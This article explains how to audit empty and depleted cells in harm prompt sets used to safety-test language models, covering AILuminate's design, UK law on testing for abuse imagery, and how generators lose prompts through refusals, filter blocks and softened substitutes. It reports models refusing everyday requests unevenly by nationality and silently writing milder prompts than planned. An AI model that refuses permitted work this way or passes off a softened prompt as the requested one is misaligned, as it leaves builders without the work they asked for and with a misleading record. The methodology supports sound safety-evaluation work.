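# Structural zeros and non-randomly missing cells in generated harm prompt sets

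## How harm prompt sets are laid out, and what an empty cell can mean

A harm prompt set is a collection of requests that a language model should refuse or handle with care, such as requests for help with a scam or for a nerve agent recipe. Testers send every prompt to the model they are testing (the target model), and a person or an automatic judge marks each response as safe or unsafe. The model's failure rate is the share of prompts that get an unsafe response.

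Builders often plan a harm prompt set as a table before anyone writes a prompt. The rows list kinds of harm, the columns list kinds of user, prompting styles or languages, and each combination, or cell, gets a quota. Each prompt the plan calls for is an intended item, even if nobody writes it. The quotas help ensure coverage, since writers without them tend to drift towards topics they find easy. The table also helps avoid confounded comparisons. If all the fraud prompts came from naive users and all the weapons prompts from crafty ones, nobody could tell whether the difference in failure rates came from the topic or the user.

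The plan also sets the weights in every average. A marginal score is a failure rate averaged over one or more of the table's factors, and the overall figure is the marginal score over all of them. If a cell ends up with few or no prompts, its share of the overall average shrinks or disappears, and the overall figure doesn't show this.

### AILuminate's table and its scoring formula

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of version 1.0, which has twelve hazard categories. Five can lead to physical harm: indiscriminate weapons, violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, and suicide or self-harm. Another five cause other kinds of harm: hate, defamation, privacy breaches, nonviolent crimes and intellectual property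 infringement. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law, are harmful only in some contexts. All twelve categories use the same two personas, both of them malicious or vulnerable. The naive user asks for the harmful thing outright. The knowledgeable user understands a little about AI safety and puts the request in a misleading context, for instance by posing as a safety researcher.

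Twelve hazards and two personas make 24 cells. MLCommons randomly drew two sets of 12,000 prompts each from one pool. One is a practice set for developers, and the other is a confidential official set for grading. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard, counted across both personas. An even split would put 500 in each cell, though a random draw may not produce exactly that number.

Three suppliers wrote the prompts in roughly equal shares, and MLCommons required each to spread its prompts evenly over hazards and personas. Suppliers could use language models but had to record for each prompt whether a model had generated or translated any part of it. One supplier, the data company Toloka, describes its process in its blog post *Standardizing AI Safety with MLCommons*. It planned prompts by category, persona, scenario and prompting technique, generated them synthetically, and then had trained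 experts check them against its guidelines. A supplier's planning table can therefore have more factors than the published one, and a prompt can drop out during generation or checking.

The score itself is simple:

score = (unsafe responses ÷ all responses) × 100%

Every response counts equally toward the overall score. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, that score is the plain average of the twelve hazard scores, so each hazard has a twelfth of the weight, or 8.3%. If one hazard lost 400 of its prompts, its weight would fall to 600 out of 11,600, or 5.2%, even if no model behaved differently.

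MLCommons then turns the score into one of five grades. "Excellent" requires an absolute score of 0.1% or less. The other four depend on the ratio of the system's score to a reference score, which MLCommons builds from the two best-scoring small open models. A ratio of 0.5 or lower gives "Very Good", and 3 or higher gives "Poor". The reference models answer the same prompts, so a bias that affects all systems should partly cancel. Ghosh and colleagues make this argument about mistakes by the automatic evaluator. It applies to missing prompts only if their loss changes both scores by the same factor, which it doesn't for a system that is unusually weak on those prompts.

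MLCommons publishes grades overall and by hazard. Grading by persona appears in the 2025 paper only as a possible improvement. A shortage of weapons prompts from knowledgeable users would therefore shift the weapons grade and the overall grade, and readers would have no separate persona result in which to notice the shortage.

Ghosh and colleagues name three major sources of uncertainty in a score: the particular prompts in the sample, evaluator error, and random variation in a system's responses. Patterned loss of prompts during production would be a fourth. Unlike ordinary sampling error, it does not shrink when the builder makes more prompts by the same process. Nothing in their account suggests that AILuminate had this problem, and the suppliers delivered an even spread. But a full quota is fairly weak evidence, because a supplier can replace a refused prompt with a milder one and still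 deliver 1,000.

MLCommons released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which added French, on 11 February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). By October 2026 the safety benchmark had reached version 1.4, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses as the baseline for its tests of deliberate attacks. It still covers the same twelve hazards. In mid-2026 the prompt counts on MLCommons' benchmark page were still those of version 1.0, with over 24,000 prompts per language, and the same page lists Chinese both as available and as in development. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 test prompts and 109 models across all its benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, cites the benchmark's grades and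 notes that several frontier models reached "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use.

The jailbreak benchmark is also a crossed table. Maple and colleagues take 24 seed prompts for each of eleven hazards, excluding specialised advice, and transform them with twelve attack techniques. They omit one technique from the quantitative results because of a limitation in the evaluator, so a whole column can be missing from a score even though its prompts exist.

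### Structural zeros and sampling zeros

A zero in a table of counts looks the same whatever produced it. *36-720* (Junker, 2007), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, gives statisticians' definitions of two kinds of zero. A structural zero, or fixed zero, is a cell with a probability of exactly zero, so no observation can fall into it. A sampling zero is a cell with a probability above zero that happened to receive no cases in the sample, though it would eventually receive one with enough further observations.

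A small table about squirrel monkeys has both kinds of empty cell. It comes from a 1980 book by the statistician Stephen Fienberg, and the software company SAS uses it in its documentation. Observers recorded 220 genital displays among six monkeys. The rows show which monkey displayed, and the columns show which monkey received the display.

| | to r | to s | to t | to u | to v | to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
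| **r** | – | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| **s** | 29 | – | 14 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| **t** | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **u** | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | 38 | 2 |
| **v** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **w** | 9 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 13 | – |

A monkey cannot display to itself, so the six diagonal cells are structural zeros. Monkey r could have displayed to w but never did during the observations, so that cell is a sampling zero. The raw data file records both kinds as 0. One line of the SAS program changes the diagonal entries to missing values, and whoever writes that line has to know that a monkey cannot display to itself, because the counts don't distinguish the two kinds of zero.

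Monkey t received 24 displays and made none. SAS deletes its row, since a model that works from row and column totals predicts zero for every cell in a row that sums to zero. Deleting the row simplifies the calculation but leaves open whether t was incapable of displaying or just didn't do so while anyone was watching. A prompt set can end up with a row like this when no prompt for a certain persona survives, and deleting that row removes the persona from the results.

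For the other five rows, SAS fits a model of independence, in which the expected count depends only on how often one monkey displays and how often the other receives. The model leaves out the diagonal and predicts 1.6 displays from s to w, where observers saw none. It fits badly (a chi-square of 135 on 15 degrees of freedom). For example, it predicts about 28 displays from s to v, where observers counted 4. Filling an empty prompt cell from its row and column totals likewise assumes that hazards and personas are independent, and the estimate can be wrong by as much.

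Junker's "fixed zeros" include both impossible cells and cells that the method of observation hides. Suppose a biologist traps animals on two occasions and catches 11 of them both times, 34 only the first time and 43 only the second. The animals that escaped both times exist, but the experiment can't count them. If the two catches are independent, their estimated number is 34 × 43 ÷ 11, or about 133. Junker contrasts this with a taste test, where it makes no sense to estimate how many people prefer Cola A to Cola A.

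For prompt sets, it helps to give these two cases separate names. The cola case is a structural zero in the narrow sense, because the combination is impossible by logic or by the definitions of the factors. The trapping case resembles a missing cell, which is a possible and intended combination that lost all its items during production. A missing cell also differs from a sampling zero. If the language model that writes the prompts (the generator) refuses every request for some combination, a thousand more requests will not fill the cell. An excluded cell is a possible combination that the builder leaves empty on purpose because a law or policy forbids writing the prompts.

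Sampling zeros should not arise where the builder fills a fixed quota for each cell. They arise when prompts are drawn at random, and they quickly become common as the number of factors grows. Junker gives the example of a true/false test with ten questions, which has 1,024 possible answer patterns, so observing them all would take a great many students. AILuminate's 24 cells are unlikely to be empty by chance, since the 10% of the practice set that MLCommons publishes, about 1,200 prompts, averages around 50 per cell. But crossing the same hazards and personas with, say, ten scenarios and four prompting techniques would give 960 cells, and an even random draw of 1,200 prompts would leave about 29% of them empty by chance.

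### A nine-cell example

A small invented prompt set illustrates the distinctions. It covers three hazards (fraud, a minor trying to buy age-restricted goods, and chemical weapons) and three personas (a 15-year-old, an untrained adult and an adult chemist). The target is 100 items for every possible cell, and the table shows how many of them reach the final set.

| Hazard | 15-year-old | Untrained adult | Adult chemist |
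|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Minor buying age-restricted goods | 100 of 100 | impossible | impossible |
| Chemical weapons | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

An adult cannot be the minor in the second hazard, so two cells are structural zeros. A 15-year-old asking about chemical weapons is unusual but possible, so that cell is included. The remaining seven cells have 700 intended items, of which 540 reach the final set. This share, the retention rate, is 77% overall. It is 100% in four cells, and 80%, 60% and 0% in the three cells of the chemical weapons row.

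The overall rate depends on how the auditor labels the three empty cells. An auditor who treats all nine cells as possible would divide 540 by 900 and report 60%, which counts prompts that nobody could write as failures of the production process. An auditor who treats all three empty cells, including the chemist's, as impossible would divide the same 540 by 600 and report 90%.

The losses also change each hazard's share of the set. Chemical weapons fall from 43% of the intended items to 26% of the retained ones, while fraud rises from 43% to 56%. Part of the unevenness existed before any losses, because the second hazard has only one possible cell and so gets 100 items, compared with 300 for fraud. A builder who prefers equal weight for each hazard can fix the number of prompts per hazard, as AILuminate does. AILuminate also has no impossible cells, because its personas differ in how they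 ask, and a request about any of its hazards can be blunt or disguised. Personas that fix a user's age or job are more likely to produce impossible cells.

### Whether the surviving prompts can stand in for the lost ones

Whether the 60 surviving prompts in a cell can represent the original 100 depends on why the other 40 are missing. Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of loss depends on, using a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

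Applying it to prompts requires defining the unit and the outcome. The unit is the intended item rather than the finished prompt, since a refused prompt may never have had any text. The outcome is whether the target model would have given an unsafe response to that item if it had reached the final set. The difficulty is that nobody observes this outcome for the lost items.

Items are missing completely at random when each is equally likely to be lost, as when a disk failure wipes out a random quarter of the prompts. The remaining prompts are then a random sample of the planned set, so the ordinary score is still right on average, but less precise.

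Items are missing at random when the chance of loss depends on recorded facts, such as the cell, but not on the outcome among items with the same recorded facts. The name is misleading because losses can be very uneven across cells. Suppose a broken template spoils 40 of the untrained adult's chemical weapons prompts, and which 40 it spoils is unrelated to how dangerous they are. Only that cell loses prompts, and the ones left are still a fair sample of it.

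Items are missing not at random (MNAR) when their absence depends on the unseen outcome, even after accounting for everything recorded about them. For example, a generator might write vague questions about chemical weapons but refuse to write detailed ones. If nobody logged how detailed each item was supposed to be, the written and refused items have identical records, even though the target model would have responded to them differently.

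The standard repair is to weight each surviving prompt by the number of items intended for its cell divided by the number retained. The 80 surviving chemical weapons prompts for the 15-year-old then count 1.25 times each, and the 60 for the untrained adult count 1.67 times each, which restores both cells to their planned weight.

Suppose that 20 of the untrained adult's 100 intended items would have drawn an unsafe response. If the loss had nothing to do with danger, about 12 of those 20 remain among the 60, and reweighting correctly turns the 12 into 20. If instead only 30% of the dangerous items remain, against 67.5% of the others, the final set still contains 60 prompts, but just 6 of them draw an unsafe response. Reweighting turns the 6 into 10, so the cell's estimated failure rate is half its true value. Reweighting can also overstate the rate. If 90% of the dangerous items and 52.5%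 of the others remain, it gives 30 unsafe responses instead of 20.

In general, let *f* be the cell's true failure rate, *a* the retention rate of the items that would draw an unsafe response, and *b* the retention rate of the others. The failure rate among the survivors is then

*af* ÷ (*af* + *b*(1 − *f*))

which equals *f* only when *a* and *b* are equal, apart from the trivial cases in which all the items or none of them would draw an unsafe response. Reweighting by cell changes how much the cell counts and does nothing to this fraction. The common claim that lost prompts make models look safe amounts to saying that *a* is smaller than *b*, and it needs evidence in each case. The retained prompts can't supply that evidence on their own, because every version of the calculation above leaves exactly 60 of them.

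The missing-data mechanism depends partly on what the builder records. If the builder had logged the planned level of detail for each item, the auditor could treat "vague" and "detailed" prompts as separate cells and reweight within each. This would correct for what looked like MNAR loss, provided that the loss is unrelated to the outcome once detail is known and that some detailed prompts survived. The mechanism also depends on the target model, so the same prompt set can have different mechanisms for different models. For a model that refuses everything, no item would have drawn an unsafe response, so the loss cannot depend on the outcome. For a model with a weakness in chemistry, the same losses can be severely MNAR.

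Reweighting doesn't help with the chemist's cell, because the weight would be 100 divided by 0 and there is no prompt to apply it to. This is true even if the prompts are missing for a harmless reason, such as a lost file that contained only that cell. Reweighting the other six cells gives a failure rate for 600 of the 700 intended items, a set in which no chemist asks about chemical weapons. A failure rate for all 700 requires either new prompts or an assumption about how the target model would have responded to the missing ones, for instance that it would respond to a chemist much as it does to an untrained adult.

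## Deciding whether an empty cell is impossible, excluded or missing

The labels in the nine-cell example were easy to assign because the example gave the reason for each empty cell. An auditor of a real prompt set has only a table with zeros in it and perhaps a planning document. The auditor can classify most of the zeros as impossible, excluded or missing by asking the following five questions in order.

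1. Do the definitions of the factors contradict each other? If they do, the cell is a structural zero. An example is a prompt style that "escalates over many turns" crossed with a conversation length of a single turn.
2. Can a competent person describe one coherent instance? A one-sentence description is enough, and it doesn't have to be a usable prompt. If someone can give one, the combination is possible.
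3. If nobody can, does an instance appear in usage logs, incident reports or another prompt set? One real instance shows that the combination is possible.
4. Does a law or policy forbid writing the prompts or obtaining the responses they ask for? If so, the cell is excluded.
5. Did anyone try to fill the cell? If the builder drew prompts at random, set no quota for the cell and happened to draw none, it is a sampling zero. If the plan called for items and none reached the final set, it is a missing cell, including when someone simply forgot to write them.

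The legal question comes before the question about attempts because nobody should write a prompt to find out whether it is lawful. It comes after the questions about possibility because a forbidden combination leaves a gap in what the score covers, while an impossible one doesn't.

If nobody can describe an instance of a combination and a search finds none, the auditor should try to state in one sentence the contradiction that would make it impossible. If the auditor can't, it is safer to treat the combination as possible, since the auditor may have failed to imagine an instance.

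| Cell | What decides it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn, escalates over many turns | The definitions contradict each other | Structural zero |
| Adult chemist, chemical weapons | Easy to describe, no rule against it, every item lost | Missing |
| Any user, sexual image of a child | Occurs in incident reports, illegal to produce | Excluded |
| Retired teacher, ransomware, random draw | Possible and allowed, but the draw didn't include it | Sampling zero |

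### Contradictions depend on exact definitions

Small changes in the wording of a definition can make a combination possible. If "escalates" means only that the request becomes more explicit, a long single message can escalate. The cell for single-message prompts that escalate is impossible only if the definition requires several messages from the user.

Even textbook examples can misclassify a cell as impossible. In Junker's example of a car insurance study, one factor is having a driver's licence and another is having had a licence suspended. Junker treats "yes" to both as a fixed zero, but a driver whose suspension ended last year could answer yes to both. The combination is impossible only if the study means a current suspension and a currently valid licence.

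Survey statisticians have long worked on impossible combinations, because a table that crosses many personal characteristics contains a lot of them. In *Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling*, Battiston and Rimella (2024) estimate how easily an intruder could identify people in an anonymised survey. They do this by estimating how many people whose combination of traits is unique in the sample are also unique in the population. Their example of a structural zero is a pregnant male. They note that such combinations can make up a very large share of a table, and that a model's performance "can deteriorate dramatically" if the analyst doesn't account for them. Without that information, a model assigns some people to the impossible cells, which leaves too few for the possible ones. They therefore extend their model to handle structural zeros.

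A survey's list of impossible combinations is unsuitable for a prompt set, because a census record has to be true of somebody but a prompt only has to be something a person could send. A man can ask a chatbot about his pregnancy because he is transgender, lying or curious about the response. Most structural zeros in a prompt set therefore come from the builder's own definitions, and redefining a factor can sometimes remove them.

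A combination can be implausible or rare without being impossible, such as a 15-year-old asking about chemical weapons. A builder who thinks a combination is too rare to matter much can give it a low weight and publish that weight. Calling it impossible sets the weight to zero and hides the choice from readers. Rarity is also a poor guide to importance in safety testing, since one successful request for a weapon could do more harm than thousands of successful requests for spam emails.

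### A generator's failure isn't evidence of impossibility

A language model's failure to fill a cell after a few hundred attempts does not show that the cell is impossible, because the model may be refusing to write prompts for a coherent combination. Refusal rates also vary between models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which complied with between 8% and 38% of them. Those models were answering prompts, but a model asked to write them can refuse in the same way.

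A generator often won't visibly fail at an impossible task. If a builder asks for a single-turn prompt that escalates over many turns, a cooperative model will probably write one message and ignore half of the instruction, so the cell fills up with mislabelled prompts. Refusals are more likely when the combination is coherent and dangerous. A long run of refusals is therefore a good reason to ask a person to describe an instance, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the cell is impossible. Neither should a model's explanation that a scenario is "unrealistic", which may just be how it phrases a refusal.

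### Child sexual abuse material and UK law

Requests for child sexual abuse material are the main case of an excluded cell. Incident reports show that such requests are possible. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for this material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The factsheet calls this a 26,385% rise on the previous year, which implies 13 videos in 2024.

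Testers face a difficulty because a test can produce the material it tests for. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images is already illegal in the UK. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* traces this to a 1994 amendment that extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. Images that look drawn or otherwise artificial can fall under a separate offence from 2009. A lawyer in the article sees a grey area between the two offences, but the uncertainty is mostly about which one applies.

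If a tester asks an image model for such an image and the model produces it, the tester may have committed a crime. The tester can't know in advance whether the model will refuse, and the legal risk is highest with the least safe models, which are the ones that most need testing.

Text carries some risk too. The factsheet quotes section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which makes it an offence to possess "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". A chatbot's saved answer could be such an item, and so could a test prompt containing part of an abuse guide for the chatbot to finish. The 2026 Act widens the offence to cover guides to making AI-generated abuse images.

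A builder can include child sexual exploitation as a hazard. AILuminate covers it, and Li and colleagues use 25 prompts on it. Whether a prompt is lawful depends on what it contains, what it is likely to elicit and where the tester works, so a builder should exclude specific cells, such as requests for images, rather than the whole hazard, and record the rule behind each exclusion.

In November 2025 the UK government announced that it would let "authorised testers" check whether AI systems can produce abuse images. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reported that the change would let technology companies and child protection charities test safeguards from the start. The amendments, which Home Office minister Lord Hanson set out on 12 November, also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent (Hanson, *Letter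 from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

The government argued in the Lords on 27 November that developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests of image generators built for abuse. According to a UK government policy paper, the amendment widened this power so that regulations can create defences to a list of offences for people whom the Secretary of State authorises.

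The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Passing the Act did not authorise any tester. The UK government's factsheet of 11 May describes the testing defence as a delegated power to permit "relevant organisations" to do this work, without naming any. A UK builder should therefore keep the cell excluded unless it can point to regulations in force that cover its own tests.

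The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates a new offence of making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating abuse images or facilitating their creation, with a maximum sentence of five years. A thing includes "information in electronic form", which could arguably cover a prompt written to get such images out of an ordinary image model. The government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. People who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence, but a safety tester couldn't be sure that it applied. The offence was still not in force after the June commencement, so courts have not had a chance to settle these points.

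The record of an exclusion needs a date as well as a reason, because the law can change. If a builder gains authorisation and adds the prompts to its plan, the cell stops being excluded and counts as missing until someone fills it.

### Weapons prompts that builders withhold

With weapons, the restriction may come from the builder's own policy. A builder might exclude prompts that contain real synthesis details because they would give anyone who obtained the prompt set part of a recipe. If the plan has a factor for technical detail, the exclusion appears as an empty cell for detailed weapons questions next to a full cell for general ones. Without that factor, the single weapons cell looks full even though it contains only general questions.

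A builder can also write the detailed prompts and test models on them, but keep them out of the public release. The cell is then empty in the download even though its prompts count toward the score, so an auditor who counts only the public prompts would wrongly report a gap. An auditor therefore needs to ask whether the builder withheld the prompts from the test or only from publication.

### A published zero needs its sampling rule

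Li and colleagues took 200 prompts from two sources: SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Their table of how many prompts each source supplied for each of 14 kinds of harm shows none from LMSYS on indiscriminate weapons. The sampling procedure doesn't let us conclude from this that chatbot users don't ask about weapons, or that someone removed the prompts when they did.

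They began with a core of ten prompts per category and took these from SORRY-Bench wherever it had enough. LMSYS prompts only made up shortfalls. SORRY-Bench had ten weapons prompts, so there was no room in the core for any from LMSYS. They then added 60 more prompts from LMSYS, with a cap of 25 prompts per category in the final set. The totals make it possible to work out which LMSYS prompts came from which step:

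| Category | SORRY-Bench | LMSYS, to complete the core | LMSYS, from the extra 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Elections | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Privacy | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Hate | 10 | 0 | 14 | 24 |
| Sexual content | 10 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 8 | 2 | 15 | 25 |

The weapons count is thus zero because a rule excluded LMSYS prompts from the core and the 60 extra prompts happened to include none about weapons. Those 60 came from a pool of 19,829 prompts, mostly about hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. If 5% of the pool, or about 990 prompts, concerned weapons, a random draw of 60 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. If the share were 1%, it would miss them more than half the time.

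The pool had also been filtered to single-turn English prompts that both OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had flagged as unsafe. If either tool tends to fail to flag calm technical questions about weapons, the ones it didn't flag never reached the pool. Llama Guard also assigned the categories, so a weapons request that it classed as a violent crime would count under violent crime rather than weapons.

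The plan set no quota for weapons prompts from LMSYS, so no intended items are missing from that cell. The weapons category received all ten of its planned prompts. "Sampling zero" is the closest label for the cell, although the core could never have included any such prompts. Readers couldn't have worked any of this out from the table without the appendix on sampling.

### A statistical screen for suspicious zeros

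An auditor can't investigate every zero in a large table with equal care, but can use quasi-independence to choose which ones to look at first. This model, which SAS used for the squirrel monkeys, leaves out the impossible cells and calculates the expected count for row *i* and column *j* as *aᵢ* × *bⱼ*, the product of a row effect and a column effect.

The screen needs counts that the builder didn't fix in advance. Suppose a builder lets a generator choose its own hazards and personas and gets these counts:

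| | Naive user | Expert | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Chemical weapons | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The auditor leaves out the suspicious cell and fits the model to the other five. The weapons row has half as many prompts as the fraud row in both of the other columns (30 against 60, and 20 against 40). The journalist column has 20 fraud prompts, so the model predicts 10 weapons prompts where the table has none. If prompts arrive independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a zero when the mean is 10 is *e*⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000.

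The auditor leaves the cell out of the fit because including its zero would lower the prediction that the zero is compared with. The prediction would fall to 50 × 20 ÷ 170, or 5.9, and the chance of a zero would rise to about 1 in 360.

The figure of 1 in 22,000 overstates the evidence because it assumes the prediction of 10 is exact, when that prediction is based on only a handful of counts. A rougher check that avoids part of this problem uses the share of weapons prompts in the first two columns, which is a third (50 of 150). If the same share held for the journalist, the chance that all 20 prompts would be about fraud is (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. That is still strong evidence that the empty cell is not due to chance. The evidence would be weaker if the generator wrote prompts in batches of near-copies, because the 20 prompts might then reflect only a few independent choices.

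When the model predicts a small count for a cell, a zero there could easily be due to chance. The monkey table had a zero where the model predicted 1.6, which should happen about one time in five. The prediction has to be at least 3 before the chance of a zero falls below 5%. That isn't enough in a large table, because even with a prediction of 5 in each of 960 cells, about six would be empty by chance.

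A low probability means that the cell doesn't fit the pattern of the other cells. The generator may have refused. The combination may be impossible, in which case the prediction of 10 is meaningless. Or the factors may really interact, as they would if journalists asked about weapons less often than their interest in fraud would suggest. The monkeys' strong preferences about whom to display to are an interaction of this kind. All three explanations give the same zero and the same prediction, so the auditor still has to go through the five questions.

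The screen can also miss serious losses. Suppose the weapons row should have been 30, 20 and 10, but the generator refused nine out of ten prompts in every cell. The row would then be 3, 2 and 1, which fits the model perfectly because the model can't distinguish an evenly depleted row from an unpopular topic. Quotas can hide losses too. If a builder keeps generating until each cell has 100 prompts, the final counts no longer show which cells fell short. The auditor can instead apply the screen to the counts from the first round of generation, before any topping up, if the builder kept them.

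In tables with three or more factors, sampling zeros can also leave a standard model without a valid best-fitting estimate. This happens in Junker's example, which has eight cells, two of them sampling zeros, but the software reports an estimate anyway. The only hints of the problem are enormous standard errors, odd-looking estimates and 21 rounds of calculation where a simpler model needed 5. One common remedy is to drop the affected cells and treat them as fixed zeros, which Junker calls practical but "somewhat unappealing" because they aren't really fixed. An auditor who does this should keep the "fixed zero" label out of the final report, because it would present possible combinations as impossible. Adding a small number to every cell, or fitting a simpler model, avoids the false label.

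### What each mistake costs

Calling a missing cell impossible removes it from the score, so the retention rate goes up, the report looks more complete, and nobody has a reason to look for the prompts again. This gives a builder who wants to show good coverage an incentive to make the mistake.

Calling an impossible cell missing adds uncertainty to the report about a failure rate that doesn't exist, and the builder may pay people to write prompts that can't be written. Junker's examples show how large the uncertainty about an unseen cell can be. In one, an estimated 133 animals escaped both rounds of trapping, with a standard error of 50. In another, which compares a census, a follow-up survey and administrative records, an estimated 382 people appear in none of them, with a standard error of 203.

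When the evidence is unclear, it is better to treat a combination as possible. If that is wrong, the table shows uncertainty that doesn't exist, but a reader can question it and the builder can correct the label. A cell wrongly labelled impossible disappears from the table, so the mistake is much harder to notice. Excluded cells need their own label because a contractor given a list of "missing" cells to refill could commit an offence by filling an excluded one.

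## Prompts lost while they are being written and reviewed by people

An auditor who finds that a cell is missing, or has only 60 of its 100 planned prompts, then has to find out where the items were lost. Typically, the builder sends the generator a request for each planned item, the generator returns a prompt, and a person approves or rejects it. An item can be lost in at least six ways before approval, and some of them leave almost no trace.

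| What happens | What the logs contain | What it can be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| The generator refuses in words | A reply such as "I can't help with that" | A finished prompt, if nobody reads it |
| The provider's filter blocks the request or the reply | An error code or block flag, and no usable text | A network fault |
| The generator returns nothing | An empty text field | A software bug |
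| The generator writes something milder | A normal reply | The intended item |
| A human writer avoids the topic | Usually nothing | A topic that nobody planned |
| A reviewer rejects the prompt | A rejection, sometimes with a reason | Ordinary quality control |

### Refusals, blocks and empty replies

Builders usually find refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, and small details of the search can greatly change the count. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models what to do in everyday cases, such as a request for housing assistance, involving Americans and North Koreans with various mental health histories. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones. But 20 of the North Korean refusals spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the original search looked only for a straight one.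 That search would have found only 38 North Korean refusals, reducing the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

In a prompt set, any refusals that the search missed would be included among the finished prompts. The target model would then receive "I can't assist with that request" as a safety test, which it would almost certainly pass.

A block, unlike a refusal, comes from a filter that the provider runs around the model, so the model may never receive the request. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, classifies the outcome of every request as a normal reply, a refusal by the model or a block by the provider. It records the prompt identifier, the system's name, the response status, a block indicator and any returned text. These records concern models under test, but the same fields would suit a prompt generator.

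Filter losses can look like technical faults when no indicator marks them as blocks. *MultiQ&A* (2025) used the older model gpt-3.5-turbo to rewrite and answer quiz questions, and lost 2,293 generations to content filtering. Of these, 1,212 appeared as invalid requests because the filter had blocked the input. The other 1,081 appeared as an "AttributeError", a general programming error that a builder could easily mistake for a bug. In *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, most of the blocks were empty responses, mainly from Google's Gemini models, though they affected well under 1% of samples.

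A single block can also remove many items at once. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) gave models up to 1,024 encyclopedia abstracts in one request, and two Chinese providers rejected the largest requests with an error that didn't identify the offending passage. A builder who asks for twenty prompts per request could lose all twenty because of one, with only one error in the log. One provider's filter let a prompt through twice and then blocked the identical prompt ten times in a row, so retention rates can change between runs even if the builder changes nothing.

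Prompt losses can differ greatly between generators. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, provider filters blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, 206 with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-6 Astra. Astra lost 50 attempts to connection failures, so a log needs separate codes for filter blocks and connection failures. Claude Opus 5 accepted some of the puzzles written as prose but refused all 120 presentations in the benchmark's "formal" condition. Losses can therefore depend on the style in a table's columns as well as the hazard in its rows.

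### Softened substitutes

A generator can also accept a request for a detailed, dangerous prompt and write a vague one. The log then contains a successful request and a prompt of the expected length, with no refusal phrase to search for.

As developers move away from flat refusals, generators asked for a harmful test prompt may more often write a harmless one instead. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give as much help as they safely can rather than refuse outright. The paper measured answers to users' requests, but the same training might also affect how a model writes test prompts.

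Studies of synthetic toxic text give more direct evidence. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reluctant or failed to write explicitly toxic text, even with instructions designed to elicit it. Even when models produce a full set of toxic text, it can be less varied than human text. *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) found that models used a small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. Other models trained on this synthetic text to clean up toxic language performed up to 30% worse than those trained on human text.

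Softening is hard to detect automatically because even people disagree about intermediate cases. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, had two annotators sort 500 model outputs into refusals, partial refusals (which do the task but add disclaimers or ethical caveats) and compliance. The annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. The automatic classifier's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 98% for refusals and 54% for partial refusals. Softened prompts may be even harder to detect because they needn't contain a disclaimer. The only reliable check is to compare each prompt with a record of what was planned for it, such as the level of technical detail.

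### How refilling to a quota hides the loss

Builders with a quota often keep sending requests until they reach it. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model write attack prompts from 45 sets of instructions and sampled until each set had produced 100. Making up for refusals this way does no harm if they are unrelated to what the prompts ask for.

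Refusal is often related to how toxic a text is. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that were asked to rewrite hateful text politely. The texts they refused to rewrite were generally more toxic than the dataset average, although two of the models showed the reverse on one dataset. If models tend to refuse the most toxic material even when asked to make it polite, they may well refuse to write it too.

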